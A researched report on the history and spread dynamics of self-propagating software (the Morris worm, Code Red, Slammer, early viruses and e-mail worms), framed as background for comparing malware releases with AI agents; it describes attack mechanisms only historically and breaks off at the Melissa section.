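# Self-propagating software released by individuals, from the Morris worm to botnets

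## What are worms, viruses and botnets?

Self-propagating software copies itself from one computer to another without a person directing each copy. Its main forms are the worm and the virus. Researchers built the earliest examples in the 1970s as demonstrations on their own networks, and in 1982 a schoolboy passed one among his friends. In November 1988 the Morris worm, written by a graduate student, reached thousands of machines on the early Internet. Students, hobbyists and small criminal groups have released many more since. Some did little more than show a message, while others wiped files, overloaded networks or gave a stranger control of the machine.

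A worm copies itself from computer to computer over a network and needs no host file. A worm on one office computer can reach all the others overnight if they share the same security hole. A virus attaches itself to a file or program and spreads when somebody opens or runs it, for example when someone opens a colleague's spreadsheet that contains an infected macro (a small program inside the document). In *The Internet Worm Incident*, Spafford (1991) explained that a worm runs by itself, whereas a virus runs only when its host program does. He wanted to name programs by how they spread rather than by the harm they do, partly because people could not agree whether the 1988 worm had been destructive at all.

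In practice, the distinction between viruses and worms is not always clear. eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* (2001) called a program named NakedWife a virus because it arrived as an e-mail attachment and somebody had to open it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classed such programs as worms in a 2005 bulletin, reprinted by the mailing list Information Security News. NIST's usage is more convenient. A mass-mailing worm sends itself to addresses it finds on the infected computer and usually relies on the recipient to open it.

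A program's payload is whatever it does on an infected machine apart from spreading. NakedWife spread by mailing itself onward, and its payload deleted vital Windows files. A patch is a software update that closes a security hole, such as the fix a phone installs during an overnight restart. It protects only the machines whose owners install it, and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, warns that attackers may keep using a hole for months or even years after the patch comes out.

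### The cycle of infection

*The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) gives a clear early description of how a self-propagating program spreads. It reports on software at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto that collected idle computers, mostly at night, and put them to work. The name "worm" came from the "tapeworm" programs in John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*. A copy on one machine queried the other machines in the order of their network numbers until an idle one answered. It then requested that the idle machine restart and load the program from it over the network. The new machine ran the program and began sending queries of its own.

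Hostile programs go through the same cycle, and they differ most in how they get their code to run. A Xerox machine restarted over the network only if its own software accepted the request, so nobody could seize it from outside. A worm without permission may instead exploit a flaw in a program that handles network traffic, guess a password, or arrive in a message that a person can be persuaded to open. To find targets, some worms try network addresses at random and others read a mail program's address book, while a virus from a floppy disk stays in memory until somebody inserts another disk.

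Each new copy of a worm also searches for machines to infect, so the number of infected machines compounds early in an outbreak. Growth slows as the worm uses up its vulnerable population, the machines it can infect. People can slow it sooner by patching, cleaning or unplugging machines.

Shoch and Hupp kept the spreading mechanism separate from the program it carried. Their simplest worm had no payload and only kept itself running. Others used the same mechanism to display a cartoon of the day or place wake-up calls by telephone. One night they left a small worm running as a test and returned to find that dozens of machines had crashed. They suspected that a copy had been corrupted in transit and crashed every machine that loaded it, while the rest of the worm kept looking for replacement machines. Some of the machines were behind locked doors, but as a precaution Shoch and Hupp had built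 in an emergency signal that ordered every copy to stop. The signal worked, but it left about 100 crashed computers. The worm did this damage without a payload, even though experts were running it in their own building with the users' cooperation.

### What a botnet adds

A botnet is a set of infected machines controlled by a common operator. NIST's *Botnet*, a glossary entry, derives the word from "robot" and "network". Household cameras and routers are everyday examples of machines that can be infected. IEEE's *What Is a Botnet?* stresses that an infected device still seems to its owner to work normally. A camera can show its usual picture while it and thousands of other devices send a website so much junk traffic that the site can no longer answer real visitors.

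A botnet's operator usually sends orders through a command server. The malicious program on each infected machine contacts this server, collects an instruction and carries it out. A plain worm's behaviour is mostly fixed when it is released, but a botnet's operator can send spam one day and attack a website the next, or rent the machines to somebody else. If defenders take over or shut down the command server, the machines stay infected but stop receiving the operator's orders.

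In a Xerox experiment in computer animation, a master machine launched several worms to gather computers. Each computer reported to the master, which then sent out descriptions of the scene and collected the finished frames. The layout was similar to a botnet's, but the users of the Xerox machines had given their consent.

A botnet can grow without a worm. The NIST entry describes criminals who build one with Trojans, programs that pose as something harmless and often do not copy themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The father of the virus* (2007) noted that many malicious programs of that time did not self-replicate, and that people caught them by visiting a rogue website. "Worm" and "virus" describe how a program spreads, while "botnet" describes who controls the infected computers, so two of these labels can apply to a single program.

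### From Creeper to Brain

Creeper, which Bob Thomas wrote in 1971 at the engineering firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, often gets credit as the first worm. It ran on the Arpanet, the research network that preceded the Internet. It would start to print a file on one computer, stop, transfer itself to another and start running there. Thomas's version only moved. His colleague Ray Tomlinson made one that sometimes left copies behind, and then wrote Reaper, a program that searched for the copies and shut them down. In OSnews' *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper*, Tomlinson recalled that the operators of the other machines were collaborators who had given permission, and that the team ran the program only a few times. He said it could have visited no more than 28 sites, because no others ran the right operating system. Popular accounts often present it instead as a prank or an outbreak.

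Elk Cloner spread without anyone's permission. Its author, Rich Skrenta, was a ninth-grader near Pittsburgh who swapped pirated games with his friends and altered the disks to show taunting messages, until many of the friends refused to take disks from him. Over a winter break he wrote the virus to alter disks automatically. When an Apple II started up from an infected disk, a copy of the virus stayed in memory, The Philadelphia Inquirer explains, and wrote itself onto any clean disk whose files the user then listed. Every 50th start-up displayed a poem with the line "It will get on all your disks". Skrenta began handing it around in early 1982. The virus could spread only on disks passed by hand, but nearly a decade later he heard of a victim who was serving as a sailor in the first Gulf War.

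Fred Cohen, then a graduate student at the University of Southern California, formally defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by altering them to include a copy of itself, which may differ from the original. The name came from his teacher Len Adleman, who told WeLiveSecurity (2017) that he was doing research on HIV in a biology lab at the time. Cohen wrote his first virus in eight hours in November 1983, placed it inside a new program for viewing file structures, and announced the program on the system's bulletin board (*Experiments with Computer Viruses*, Cohen 1984). In each of five trials, the virus gained full rights over a shared computer within an hour, and once in under five minutes.

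The virus exploited no bug that a patch could fix. It was hidden in a useful-looking program and acted with the access of whoever ran that program. Cohen later measured how users on two systems shared programs and found that a small number of accounts were responsible for most of the sharing. On one of the systems, he estimated that a virus would spread to 160 users on average from a system account, compared with 24 from an ordinary user's account. In *Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1987) also argued on theoretical grounds that defense against viruses is infeasible for large classes of systems.

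In 1986, Brain became the first virus for computers running Microsoft's DOS. Amjad and Basit Alvi, two brothers with a computer repair business in Lahore, wrote it and put their contact details in the code. Accounts of their motive differ. The Philadelphia Inquirer repeats the common version, that they meant to punish software pirates. In a video interview described in Help Net Security's *Brain*, the brothers said they had been testing the new DOS for multitasking and security holes. In TRT World's *The making of the first computer virus* (2019), Amjad said the virus was a way to track who used their software, and that he had copied it onto the disk of a client who was paying badly, with a warning not to give the disk to anyone.

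It is also uncertain how far Brain spread. TRT World cites estimates that it infected more than 100,000 computers between 1986 and 1989, while The Juggernaut's *How Two Pakistani Brothers Created the World’s First PC Virus* reports at least 100,000 infected disks in the United States alone. These figures are not directly comparable, and neither appears to come from a systematic count.

### Releases by individuals

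Creeper, the Xerox worms and Cohen's viruses all ran with the consent of the people in charge of the machines. Elk Cloner and Brain did not. The programs that matter for a comparison with AI are those like Elk Cloner and Brain, which students, hobbyists or small criminal groups released onto other people's computers. State operations are excluded because they show what an intelligence service can do and are much weaker evidence of what one person can do. Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site and which press reports attribute to the United States and Israel, had government money and staff and a chosen target. So did NotPetya in 2017, if the several governments that blamed Russian military intelligence are right.

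Several famous worms have no publicly identified author, so treating them as the work of individuals is only a reasonable guess. They include Code Red (2001), Slammer (2003) and the Father Christmas worm, which appeared on a NASA network seven weeks after the Morris worm, carried a holiday greeting, and came from a computer in Switzerland. This also limits what anyone can say about motives. Keith Bostic, who fought the Morris worm at Berkeley, told eWeek in 2001 that worm authors were mostly kids having fun and showing off. He may well have been right about the ones who were identified, but those who stayed hidden could have been different. By 2007, The Philadelphia Inquirer was describing virus writers who worked for profit and tried not to attract attention.

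This report compares worms, viruses and botnets with AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps without a person choosing each step. Suppose many people can run one and nearly all of them are careful. If one careless person is enough to release a program that acts by itself, does the least careful of them determine the level of harm for everyone?

Cohen ran into a small version of this problem in 1984, when administrators responded to his results by banning further experiments. He objected that telling users not to launch attacks accomplishes little, because trustworthy users wouldn't launch them anyway and the others can't be trusted to comply. He was arguing for open experiments, but the difficulty is more general. If the least careful actor determines how much harm is done, outbreaks should have been about as bad as their most reckless authors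 made them, however well everyone else behaved. If not, much of the difference between a nuisance and a disaster should come from other factors, such as how many machines were vulnerable, how soon their owners patched them, and whether the author's code worked.

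## What did the Morris worm do in 1988?

The Morris worm was the first program to disrupt the Internet as a whole. In late 1988 the network linked about 60,000 computers, mainly at universities, laboratories and military sites. Seeley (1989) wrote in *A Tour of the Worm* that the worm infected "hundreds or thousands" of them within hours. It had no payload, deleted no files and stole no data, but it made many machines unusable because new copies accumulated on computers that were already infected.

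### The author and his aim

Robert Tappan Morris, who wrote the worm, was a first-year doctoral student in computer science at Cornell. His father was chief scientist of the National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency. Morris had studied at Harvard and, according to The Harvard Crimson (1988), had worked in a computing laboratory there until that summer.

According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit appeals decision that upheld his conviction, Morris began work in October 1988 on a program that would demonstrate how weak network security was by exploiting flaws he had found. He wanted it to spread widely without drawing attention. It was supposed to take up little computer time, and he made it hard to detect and read so that other programmers could not easily kill it. He released it from a machine at MIT to hide that it came from Cornell.

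Morris also tested parts of the worm before releasing it. In *With Microscope and Tweezers*, which describes how a team at MIT analysed the worm, Eichin and Rochlis (1989) report that Cornell's mail logs showed tests of one of its attacks from 19 October.

Spafford, in *A Failure to Learn from the Past* (2003), was more cautious about the motive, because Morris had never discussed it in public. The worm contained no code written to do damage, although Morris plainly had the skill to add some. Starting it took such a complicated command that Spafford thought an accidental release unlikely. Morris sent it onto strangers' computers with no way to stop its spread, such as the emergency stop in the Xerox worms. This evidence fits the court's view that he meant the worm to spread and stay hidden, but it doesn't show how much he thought about what might go wrong.

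### How the worm got in

The worm arrived in two parts. The first was a 99-line program, which the target machine compiled (translated into instructions the machine could run). This program connected back to the computer it had come from and fetched the main worm, which then gathered the names of other machines from local files and network tables and tried to break into them.

*Computer Security* (Hoy, Brewer and colleagues, 1989), a report to Congress by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), lists four ways the worm spread. Two used flaws in common programs. Sendmail, which delivered electronic mail, had a testing mode that let strangers send it commands instead of a message, and many suppliers and administrators left that mode on. Finger, which looked up details such as a user's full name or telephone number, read a line of text without checking its length. The worm sent a line too long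 for the space available, and the excess overwrote nearby memory and made the machine run the worm's instructions.

The worm could spread without exploiting a flaw in any program, by using trusted logins and guessed passwords. Many users kept a list of machines from which they could log in without a password, and the worm read these lists and tried the machines on them. Unix, the operating system on all the infected machines, kept passwords in scrambled form in a file that anyone on the machine could read, so the worm could scramble a guess in the same way and look for a match. It tried the account name and the user's name, then a list of 432 words, then the machine's spelling dictionary. According to Spafford, some sites reported that this broke more than half of their passwords. Since people often used the same password everywhere, one correct guess could open their accounts on other machines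 too.

A patch could close the holes in sendmail and finger, but it wouldn't stop people from choosing passwords that were easy to guess. Like Cohen's virus, a worm that logged in with a guessed password had the access of a legitimate user.

The worm's main limit was hardware. Morris had prepared only two versions of the main program, one for Sun-3 workstations and one for Digital Equipment Corporation's VAX computers, both running Berkeley Unix. The finger attack worked only on the VAX. On a Sun it crashed the finger program, though Spafford noted that Morris could have written a working Sun version within hours. A Berkeley researcher told the GAO that about three-quarters of the computers on the Internet used some form of Unix, and only some of those were vulnerable. The University of Pennsylvania logged 210 attempts in twelve hours, but none of the machines attacked there was susceptible.

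### The first night

The logs show the worm running at Cornell at about 5 p.m. Eastern time on Wednesday 2 November. This was either a last test or the release itself. By about 6 p.m. the worm was on a public-access machine at MIT that was notorious for its security holes. Half an hour later an infected machine in Pittsburgh passed it to the RAND Corporation. It reached Stanford by 9 p.m. and Berkeley just after 10 p.m. Before midnight it had also reached Princeton, Maryland, Dartmouth, Utah and an Army research laboratory.

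At Berkeley, two programmers spotted the worm quickly because their machine was unusually busy. Elsewhere, people mistook it for an ordinary fault. Pascal Chesnais of the MIT Media Lab thought a local program had run out of control, stopped it, and went out to dinner. When he and his colleagues realized that it was coming from outside, they cut the lab off from the campus network. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, staff member Russell Brand found strangely named files on his computer and called fellow students at Berkeley, who had discovered the worm a couple of hours earlier. Spafford found Purdue's machines overloaded at 7:30 on Thursday morning, blamed a recurring hardware problem, and asked for a restart. The load kept him from reading his mail, which already contained a warning with a partial fix.

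Morris had realized during the night that the worm was reinfecting machines much faster than he had expected. He telephoned a friend at Harvard, Andy Sudduth, who posted an anonymous warning at 3:34 a.m. with three steps to prevent infection, one of which was to fix finger or switch it off. Eichin and Rochlis found that the warning sat on one relay machine for 20 hours and took six more to reach MIT, partly because the worm had clogged the network. The delay mattered because the first patch, which Keith Bostic of Berkeley sent out shortly before 6 a.m., covered only sendmail, and he did not post one for finger until 7:19 that evening.

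### The one-in-seven rule

Morris had foreseen that several copies on one machine would slow it down and reveal the worm, so he designed each new copy to check whether another was already running. He also foresaw that an administrator could defend a machine with a small program that always answered "yes", which would make every new copy leave. According to the Second Circuit, he got around this by making the worm stay every seventh time it received a "yes". In Spafford's reading of the code, the choice was random, and one copy in seven became "immortal", meaning that it never checked for others. Either way, about one in seven new copies would stay on a machine that was already infected.

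Suppose the worm reaches one machine 100 times. If every new copy had obeyed the check, one would be running at the end. Under the one-in-seven rule, an average of 100 ÷ 7, or about 14, copies stay for good. The chance that none stays is (6/7)^100, or about one in five million. The table below extends the calculation, assuming that every attempt succeeds, nobody restarts the machine, and all programs get equal turns on the processor.

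| Times the worm reaches the machine | Average number of copies that stay | Share of the processor left for one other busy program |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 35 | 5 | 1/6 |
| 100 | 14 | 1/15 |
| 225 | 32 | 1/33 |

The last row is based on a real log from a computer in the University of Chicago physics department, which recorded more than 225 attempts from machines at Cornell between midnight and 7:30 a.m., about 30 an hour. If every attempt at that rate had succeeded, the Chicago computer would have gained a permanent copy every 14 minutes, and more than 100 copies would have arrived in under three and a half hours.

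Morris had expected restarts to clear the copies away, since switching a machine off killed the worm and most machines were switched off every week or two. If the worm had reached a machine once a day, the rule would have added roughly one lasting copy a week, and the plan might have worked. But he badly underestimated how often the worm would return to the same machine. Each lasting copy also searched for new targets, so infected machines received more infection attempts as the worm spread.

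Other details of the code made things worse. A copy that was due to quit first worked through part of its password list, so at any moment a machine was also running copies that had not yet quit. On a very busy machine the check could fail, and copies that should have quit then stayed indefinitely. After 12 hours a copy also cleared its record of which machines it had infected or found immune, so it could try to infect them again.

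The worm overloaded these computers by running many copies of itself, not by delivering a payload. Each copy guessed passwords, which takes a lot of processor time, and a few dozen copies left little for anything else. Administrators could see this in the load average, a measure of how many programs are waiting for a turn on the processor. On a Utah machine that normally stayed below 10, it climbed to 100 within about an hour of infection. Princeton's main computer reached 68 and crashed. Other machines failed when they ran out of memory or of room in the list of running programs. Spafford judged that the immortal copies were probably the main cause of the overloading.

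### How many machines did it infect?

Most accounts repeat the figure of 6,000 infected machines, which began as a guess. On Thursday evening, a Boston television crew interviewed two MIT officials, who said that the Internet had 60,000 host computers and that perhaps 10% of MIT's 2,000 had the worm. Eichin and Rochlis call that infection rate "a pure guess", though one that seemed reasonable at the time. Reporters applied the 10% to the whole network and got 6,000. Some explained the calculation, while others wrote that the worm had hit at least 6,000 machines.

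The calculation works only if MIT was typical, and infection rates varied enormously between sites. At one center of the research institute SRI, between a third and a half of more than 120 machines had the worm, whereas the machines it attacked at Pennsylvania were all immune. According to a message from Stanford, which mentioned some 2,500 computers, the worm had reached most of the Unix machines on campus. Taken literally, the message would mean that Stanford alone accounted for a large part of any plausible total.

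Hoy and colleagues cite an unnamed Harvard researcher who queried users over the Internet and concluded that the worm had infected between 1,000 and 3,000 machines. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer and security expert then visiting Harvard, estimated that it had infected about 2,000 within fifteen hours. That is the middle of the unnamed researcher's range, and the two may well be the same person, so the estimates shouldn't count as independent. Spafford raised his estimate over time. In his earlier report he wrote that the worm affected less than 5% of machines, which would be under 3,000, but by 2003 he was giving 3,000 to 6,000.

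About once in every 15 infections, the worm was supposed to send a tiny message to a computer at Berkeley. A program there could have recorded where each message came from, which might have produced a better count, but a mistake in the worm's code meant that it never sent any. Nobody found such a program at Berkeley either, and Spafford thought the routine might only have been a trick to throw suspicion on Berkeley. An estimate of 1,000 to 3,000 has slightly better support than 6,000, because somebody made inquiries before arriving at it. By every estimate, the worm missed at least nine-tenths of the network.

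### The clean-up

University staff did most of the work of stopping the worm. In its first message, Berkeley included the sendmail patch and suggested that administrators rename the compiler. The worm needed the compiler to build its first part on each new machine, so renaming it blocked the worm however it arrived. On Thursday evening, staff at Purdue found another remedy that required no change to system programs, and posted it at once. Meanwhile, teams at MIT and Berkeley reconstructed readable code from the running worm, and both finished on Friday morning. By Friday evening, two days after the release, most sites were free of the worm.

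Staff at MIT's statistics center kept removing the worm from individual machines, but it returned from other computers in the same office. On Thursday afternoon, Purdue found that the worm had used another route to reinfect machines with the new version of sendmail. People at Berkeley and MIT had known for more than 12 hours that the sendmail patch alone was not enough, but none of them had told everyone else.

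Many administrators disconnected their machines from the network. This protected the machines, or at least kept them from spreading the worm further, but it also cut the administrators off from the mailing lists that carried the fixes. Chesnais closed the Media Lab's mail with a notice that the lab would wait until someone found a cure and a way of "telling everyone how to do it without using email". The Defense Department shut the links between its Milnet network and the Arpanet for almost a day. Spafford's warning, sent at 8:18 on Thursday morning, did not reach the University of Maryland until 9 that night. MIT and Berkeley never cut their outside connections, so they could exchange code while they analyzed the worm.

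Hoy and colleagues accept that disconnecting worked in the short run, but they found that it delayed the fixes. Sites that lacked expertise had the most reason to disconnect, but they also most needed outside help. Researchers at Los Alamos received conflicting advice and had no Unix expert on site to evaluate it. Almost a month after the worm appeared, some sites had still not reconnected their computers and several suppliers had not issued patches, although Sun had reportedly published one within five days. Most of the cost was staff time, and the Harvard researcher estimated the total at between $100,000 and $10 million.

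On 8 November officials and researchers met at the National Computer Security Center and concluded that an informal circle of Unix experts had stopped the worm, with little help from the government. They called for a permanent center where people could report such emergencies. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, then founded the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), later known as the CERT Coordination Center, at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT began with five staff and more than 100 specialists on call, and it could recommend measures but not order them. The GAO report dates its founding to mid-November. Spafford places it after a separate break-in on the Milnet on 29 November. In his view, that break-in moved DARPA to act because it came so soon after the worm.

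### What small changes would have done

Computer experts told the GAO that a few changes to the worm could have caused widespread damage. Hoy and colleagues report that, with slight additions, it could have erased files on the infected machines or altered them for weeks without being noticed. This was an untested judgment, but people who had read the code line by line agreed with it. The MIT team decided not to publish its reconstruction of the worm because anyone could have added "a new, destructive line or two" and released it again. A worm that wiped each machine immediately could not have used that machine to spread, so a version that waited first would have been more dangerous.

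Morris could just as easily have changed the one-in-seven rule. If he had chosen one in 700, the Chicago machine would have taken almost a day, rather than 14 minutes, to gain each permanent copy. Copies waiting to quit would still have slowed the machine somewhat. But the heavy load exposed the worm at Berkeley within minutes, and a lighter load would have given administrators much less reason to look.

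## How fast can a worm spread?

The Morris worm spread across the Internet in one night, but nobody could measure its growth. Researchers were able to measure two later worms much better. The second version of Code Red, which attacked Microsoft's web server software, infected about 359,000 machines in under 14 hours on 19 July 2001. Slammer, which attacked Microsoft's database software on 25 January 2003, infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. A simple model from the study of infectious disease explains most of the difference.

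Researchers found few clues to who wrote Code Red and Slammer. Code Red left the words "Hacked by Chinese" on some websites, but *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and claffy, 2002) found no evidence for or against Chinese involvement. It traced the first version to three machines, two in the United States and one in China, which the worm's author had probably broken into. Slammer left even fewer clues. According to *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), nobody claimed the worm or found the first machine it infected. The paper rated the coding as decent but unremarkable, and much of the code came from an attack program that somebody else had published.

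### The epidemic model

A computer connected directly to the Internet has a numerical address. IPv4, the addressing system in use at the time, allows 2^32 addresses, or about 4.3 billion. Code Red and Slammer picked addresses at random and tried to infect whatever was there, which researchers call scanning.

Suppose that N of these addresses belong to vulnerable machines and that each infected machine tries s addresses per second. Each attempt has a chance of N / 2^32 of reaching a vulnerable machine. At the start of the outbreak, one infected machine therefore infects others at an average rate of

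K = s × N / 2^32 per second.

As the worm spreads, more of its attempts reach machines that it has already infected. Let i be the infected share of the vulnerable population. Only a fraction 1 − i of the successful hits now produces a new infection, so each infected machine adds K × (1 − i) new ones per second. There are N × i infected machines, and together they add N × i × K × (1 − i). Dividing by N gives the equation that Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, applied to Code Red:

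di/dt = K·i·(1 − i)

Early on, the infected share i is tiny and 1 − i is close to 1, so i grows exponentially, in proportion to e^(Kt). Its doubling time is ln 2 / K, or about 0.69 / K.

The full solution is i = e^(K(t−T)) / (1 + e^(K(t−T))), where T is the moment at which half the vulnerable machines are infected. Its graph over time is an S-shaped curve. The number of infected machines rises fastest at the halfway point, where i × (1 − i) is largest. After that, a growing share of attempts reaches machines that are already infected, and growth stops at saturation, when no vulnerable machines are left to infect.

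The number of vulnerable machines, N, limits how many the worm can infect. It also affects how fast the worm spreads, because the growth rate, K, is proportional to N. If owners patch half of the vulnerable machines before the worm appears, the number of infections takes twice as long to double.

The model assumes that every infected machine has the same K, that targets are random, and that nobody patches, cleans or switches off a machine during the outbreak. It also assumes that reinfecting a machine has no effect. The Morris worm would fit the model badly, because it took its targets from local files and each extra copy on a machine also searched for targets.

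### Slammer in the model and in the data

Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, estimated that an infected machine made about 4,000 attempts per second on average in the early phase. With 75,000 vulnerable machines, the formula gives

K = 4,000 × 75,000 / 4,294,967,296 ≈ 0.07 per second

and a doubling time of 0.69 / 0.07, or about 10 seconds. Each infected machine would find a new victim roughly every 14 seconds. The table below follows the model from a single infected machine.

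| Time since release | Infected machines | Share of vulnerable population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 66 | 0.1% |
| 2 minutes | 4,100 | 5.5% |
| 3 minutes | 59,500 | 79% |
| 4 minutes | 74,700 | 99.6% |

Someone who noticed the worm after two minutes, when it had infected about one in 18 vulnerable machines, would have had about 40 seconds before it reached half of them.

The measured doubling time, published as 8.5 ± 1 seconds, is close to the calculated 10 seconds, but the agreement is partly accidental. The same report gives K as about 7 per minute, which implies a doubling time (ln 2 / K) of 5.9 seconds. The published figure instead matches 1 / K, the time in which the infected population grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. The much-quoted doubling time of 37 minutes for Code Red seems to contain the same mistake, because the fitted K of 1.6 per hour gives 37.5 minutes for 1 / K and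 only 26 minutes for a true doubling.

A K of 7 per minute would require about 125,000 vulnerable machines at 4,000 attempts per second. That is possible because the count of 75,000 is a lower bound, so Slammer's true doubling time was probably between 6 and 10 seconds.

Slammer spread quickly because it fitted into a single 404-byte packet that needed no reply, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed. The fastest machine the researchers observed made 26,000 attempts per second. Code Red, by contrast, had to open a connection to each target and wait for an answer, and most random addresses never answered.

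This speed also soon made the outbreak depart from the model, because copies of the worm competed for network capacity and some networks failed under the load. Worldwide scanning levelled off after about three minutes at some 55 million attempts per second. That is about 730 for each of the 75,000 infected machines, less than a fifth of the early average. The last rows of the table therefore overstate how fast the worm spread, although the real outbreak was still nearly complete within ten minutes.

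Moore and colleagues also concluded that a worm that guesses addresses can spread quickly among machines running less popular software. At Slammer's scanning rate, the formula gives a population of 20,000 such machines a doubling time of 37 seconds. People had thought populations of that size or smaller too sparse for this kind of worm.

### How researchers counted the infected machines

Researchers could not inspect every computer on the Internet, so they used network telescopes. A network telescope is a block of Internet addresses that receives little or no legitimate traffic, so anything that arrives there is suspicious. A worm that picks addresses at random will sometimes pick one in the block, and the telescope records the attempt and the address it came from.

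The main telescope for Code Red, at the University of California, San Diego, covered one in 256 of all IPv4 addresses. CAIDA's *The UCSD Network Telescope* explains that it should therefore receive about one in 256 of a random worm's attempts. Multiplying its count of attempts by 256 gives an estimate for the whole Internet. Two smaller blocks of addresses at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory provided more data. To avoid counting stray traffic, the researchers treated a machine as infected only if it had sent at least two attempts to addresses where no computer existed.

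A larger telescope detects a given machine sooner. *Network Telescopes* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2004) calculates the average detection time for a machine that probes ten random addresses per second, about the rate of Code Red. The time is 26 seconds for a telescope as large as San Diego's, 1.8 hours for one with a 65,536th of the address space, and more than 13 years for a single address.

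Researchers count the addresses that attempts come from as well as the attempts themselves, because a few fast machines produce as much scanning as many slow ones. Internet providers often give a customer a new address at each connection, so one infected computer can be counted several times. Between 2 and 16 August 2001, the telescope recorded two million addresses spreading Code Red, but never more than 143,000 in any ten minutes. The count can also be too low, because a whole office may share one address. The figure of 359,000 is more reliable than later totals because it covers a single day, before many computers had changed address.

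When Slammer spread, only about one in 16,000 Internet addresses was monitored. Monitoring recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half-hour. The real number was higher, because a fault in the worm's random-number routine prevented some copies from ever trying a monitored address.

### Code Red's curve

The second version of Code Red differed from its slow predecessor mainly in a corrected random-number routine. It appeared at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July and grew exponentially from 11:00 until about 16:30. At its peak it infected more than 2,000 machines a minute. Its author had programmed it to stop spreading at midnight, and it did.

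Staniford and colleagues fitted their equation to hourly counts of attempts recorded at one organisation, the Chemical Abstracts Service, and got a K of 1.8 per hour, which means a doubling time of 23 minutes. With 359,000 vulnerable machines, that K implies that each infected machine made about six attempts per second. Moore and colleagues observed roughly 11 per second, and the later telescope study gives a range of 5 to 10. The estimate from this two-input formula is therefore within a factor of two of the observed rates.

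The model is less reliable for counting vulnerable machines. Some infected computers had wrong clocks and kept the worm alive until 1 August, when it was programmed to start spreading again. This time K was only about 0.7 per hour. The program had not changed, so Staniford and colleagues inferred that the number of vulnerable machines had fallen to less than 40% of the July figure. Direct evidence points to a smaller decline. The telescope recorded about 275,000 infected addresses on 1 August, roughly three-quarters of the July figure, and a survey of machines infected in July found that only 32% had been patched before the worm returned.

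### When removals outpace infections

In the simple model, an infected machine stays infected forever, so every outbreak ends in saturation. To see how one can end sooner, let r be the removal rate, the share of infected machines that people clean, patch or disconnect per hour, and let u be the share of the vulnerable population that is still open to infection. The infected share then changes at the rate

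di/dt = i × (K·u − r)

The outbreak grows only while K × u is greater than r. At the start u is close to 1, so an outbreak with K below r never grows. An infected machine stays infected for 1 / r hours on average, and it must infect more than one other machine in that time for the outbreak to grow.

*Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2002) describes this threshold, which comes from a standard model of human epidemics. Code Red's K was 1.8 per hour. If people had removed infected machines at a rate of 0.9 per hour, the doubling time would have lengthened from 23 to 46 minutes, and growth would have stopped once half of the vulnerable population had been infected or patched.

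Real removal rates were far below this threshold. To keep Code Red from growing in its first hours, people would have had to deal with each infected machine within about 33 minutes on average. In the last week of July, when the worm was widely reported in the news, the share of patched machines rose by only about 1.5 percentage points a day. Slammer would have required removal within about 14 seconds. Many sites began blocking its traffic within an hour, but by then it had infected almost every machine it could. Only an automatic defense could have met the threshold, and researchers later tested this idea in studies of quarantine.

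Removal may still have made a difference to Code Red. Staniford and colleagues concluded that the worm had found nearly all the vulnerable servers a few hours before midnight, but Zou and colleagues estimate that only about 60% of the vulnerable machines online were infected at 19:00 UTC. Their model also removes machines that owners patched before the worm arrived, and it lets the infection rate fall as the worm congests the network. It accounts for the decline in scanning over the last hours of the day, before the worm's programmed stop. A model with more adjustable parameters will usually fit better, and neither team could count the vulnerable machines directly. But the simple model must be missing something, because it cannot explain the observed decline in scanning.

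### Worms that wait for people

Mass-mailing worms differ from the model in two ways. Their speed depends on when people read their mail and how many fall for the trick, so faster computers and connections hardly help. They also spread through address books instead of choosing targets at random, so they can reach only people listed in the address book of someone already infected.

Newman, Forrest and Balthrop (2002), in *Email networks and the spread of computer viruses*, mapped an email network from the address books of 16,881 users at a large university. Only about a quarter of the users had an address book, but the average across all users was 3.4 contacts within the university. As a rough rule, a worm spreads when each infection leads to more than one other, so it would spread easily here if everyone opened the message. By the same rule, it would die out if fewer than about 30% did. The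 real threshold was probably lower, because people with large address books also tended to appear in many other people's.

Even if every recipient opened the message and nobody had protection, an outbreak on this network would reach about 54% of users. The others were out of reach because no chain of address books led to them from the well-connected core.

How quickly a worm must be removed to stop its spread also depends on who is connected to whom. Draief and colleagues proved in *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* that a small outbreak stays small if the ratio of the cure rate to the infection rate exceeds the network's spectral radius, a number that rises as the network becomes better connected. Protecting well-chosen users can therefore limit an outbreak much more than protecting the same number at random. In the university's network, random protection reduced the largest possible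 outbreak only slowly, but protecting the 10% of users with the largest address books nearly eliminated it.

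## How did amateurs' e-mail worms reach millions of computers?

Between 1999 and 2004, a few mass-mailing worms disrupted offices around the world. Their known authors were a contract programmer in New Jersey, a student in Manila, a 20-year-old in the Netherlands and a German teenager, who also wrote a worm that spread without e-mail. The mass-mailing worms spread so far mainly because most offices used the same software, which ran a stranger's program when somebody opened an attachment. The number of infected computers is uncertain. The best counts are in the hundreds of thousands. The press has reported much larger figures, such as 45 million for ILOVEYOU, usually without saying who counted.

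### Melissa

In March 1999 David L. Smith, a contract programmer, used a stolen America Online account to post an infected Word document to a sex-themed newsgroup, a kind of Internet discussion board. He was 30, according to The Register's *Justice mysteriously delayed for ‘Melissa’ author* (2001). The document promised passwords for pornographic websites, and opening it ran a macro.

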